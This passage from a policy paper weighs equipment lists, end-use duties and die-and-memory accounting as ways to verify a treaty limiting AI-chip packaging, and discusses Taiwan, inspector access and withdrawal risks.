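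A treaty with only an end-use duty would keep most of the illustrative clause but drop Annex B and the rules that depend on it. Its strongest feature would be the accounts of dies and finished chips, which would matter more than any promise by the buyer. The combined design would use the whole clause. The table shows how each design would handle four difficult cases.

| Case | Item list only | End-use duty only | End-use duty and short list |
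|---|---|---|---|
| A new type of bonder | Covered only if the list's wording fits | Covered when someone uses it for AI chips | Covered by use, and the technical body can then list it |
| A second-hand tool that moves to another site | Covered if listed, and the register shows the move | Covered, but hard to notice | Easy to trace if listed, hard if not |
| A home-made tool | The owner has to register it, but there is no sale to reveal it | Covered, and the accounts may reveal its use | The same as under the end-use duty |
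| A plant that packages phone and AI chips | The register shows the tools but not what they package | Covered for AI chips only | Covered for AI chips, with extra attention to the listed tools |

A list may miss a new bonder. Hybrid bonding, for example, may need separate machines to place and anneal the dies. If a list covers machines that "align and join" dies, a company could argue that neither machine does both. The end-use duty avoids this argument because it covers joining the dies, however many machines are involved. A plant using the process would have to be declared, and inspectors would probably see the new machines there before the treaty's members had agreed on how to describe them.

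The item list is most useful for second-hand tools. Suppose a car-chip packaging company sells an old bonder to a dealer, who sells it to a start-up in the same country. Under an end-use duty alone, the dealer may have no reason to suspect that the start-up will package AI processors. With a list, the dealer would be allowed to deliver the bonder only to a declared site, and the register would record the move. Governments would first have to register the tools already in use, since a seller could otherwise claim that an old machine had never existed.

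A packaging company could also build its own bonder from ordinary cameras and motors. Customs officers would never see the machine, and a company that wanted to hide it would not register it. But the bonder is useless without processor dies and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert plants cannot currently make frontier AI chips, because chip factories are too large and complex to build in secret. A secret packaging plant would therefore probably need dies from a factory that inspectors already monitored, and that factory's accounts should show a shortage of dies.

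The accounts have to be very accurate for this to work. If a factory produced a million processor dies a year, a tolerance of 1 per cent would allow 10,000 to disappear unnoticed. Those would be enough for 5,000 accelerators with two dies each, like Nvidia's Blackwell. Even if each accelerator were no more powerful than Nvidia's older H100, together they would have more than 300 times the computing power of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites.

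A treaty should therefore set the tolerance as a small fixed number of dies, not a percentage. The secret plant would also need 40,000 memory stacks, at eight per accelerator, so someone would have to falsify both processor and memory records, which would usually belong to different companies.

Under an item list, members would have to either restrict all the work of a plant that packages both AI and phone chips or accept not knowing how it used its tools. Under the end-use duty, inspectors would count only the packages that met the treaty's definition. The MIRI draft argues that AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips, partly because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would still need some access to the phone-chip production lines to check that no AI chips were being packaged there, and phone companies might object.

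The combined design is the best of the three, but much of its effectiveness comes from the accounts of dies and memory. The list is most useful at borders and for tools that change hands. If negotiators had to choose, an end-use duty with reliable accounts would probably be better than a longer equipment list without them.

### Objections

A member could obey the treaty for years, acquire bonders, and then withdraw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that shared export controls can withstand a country's later decision to break them. The illustrative clause has the same weakness, because a bonder keeps working after its owner's government withdraws. Limiting total packaging capacity would help, as would refusing new tools to plants that already have enough. But these measures would keep the industry largely where it is now, and countries without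 packaging plants might see the treaty as a cartel.

Taiwan is a particular difficulty because TSMC dominates the most advanced packaging, and a treaty led by the United States and China would have to apply on an island that China claims. The MIRI draft suggests following the precedent of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement might work for packaging plants, although they matter far more to Taiwan's economy than its reactors do.

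Companies will also worry about secrets, because an inspector who sees how a plant joins dies could learn things that a competitor would pay for. Inspectors can do part of the job from outside. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving them. Inspectors could probably use X-rays to tell a package with memory stacks from a phone chip without learning much about the design. But chips are much smaller than missiles, and watching the gates would not show what happened to the scrap.

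Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single check is likely to be enough to protect chips from tampering during design and manufacture, and they recommend several layers of defence. The same is probably true of counting chips. Tool registers, die accounts and inspections can each fail, but a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all three.

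A packaging duty would also not affect chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become the hardest part of enforcing an AI treaty, because better algorithms may let smaller clusters do dangerous things. They add that the problem becomes easier if no new chips can escape monitoring. This is a good reason to start with production, but the duty would be much less useful if it came after governments had lost track of large stockpiles.

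Governments may refuse to let inspectors in. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classes this as reversible, since a government can change its mind, and considers losing track of new chip production harder to recover from. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks monitoring production is much easier than finding chips after they have been sold, because so few factories make them. Governments could therefore start registering packaging tools and keeping die accounts before they agree on any limit for AI chips. The records would also be useful for existing export controls and would give inspectors a baseline if a treaty followed.
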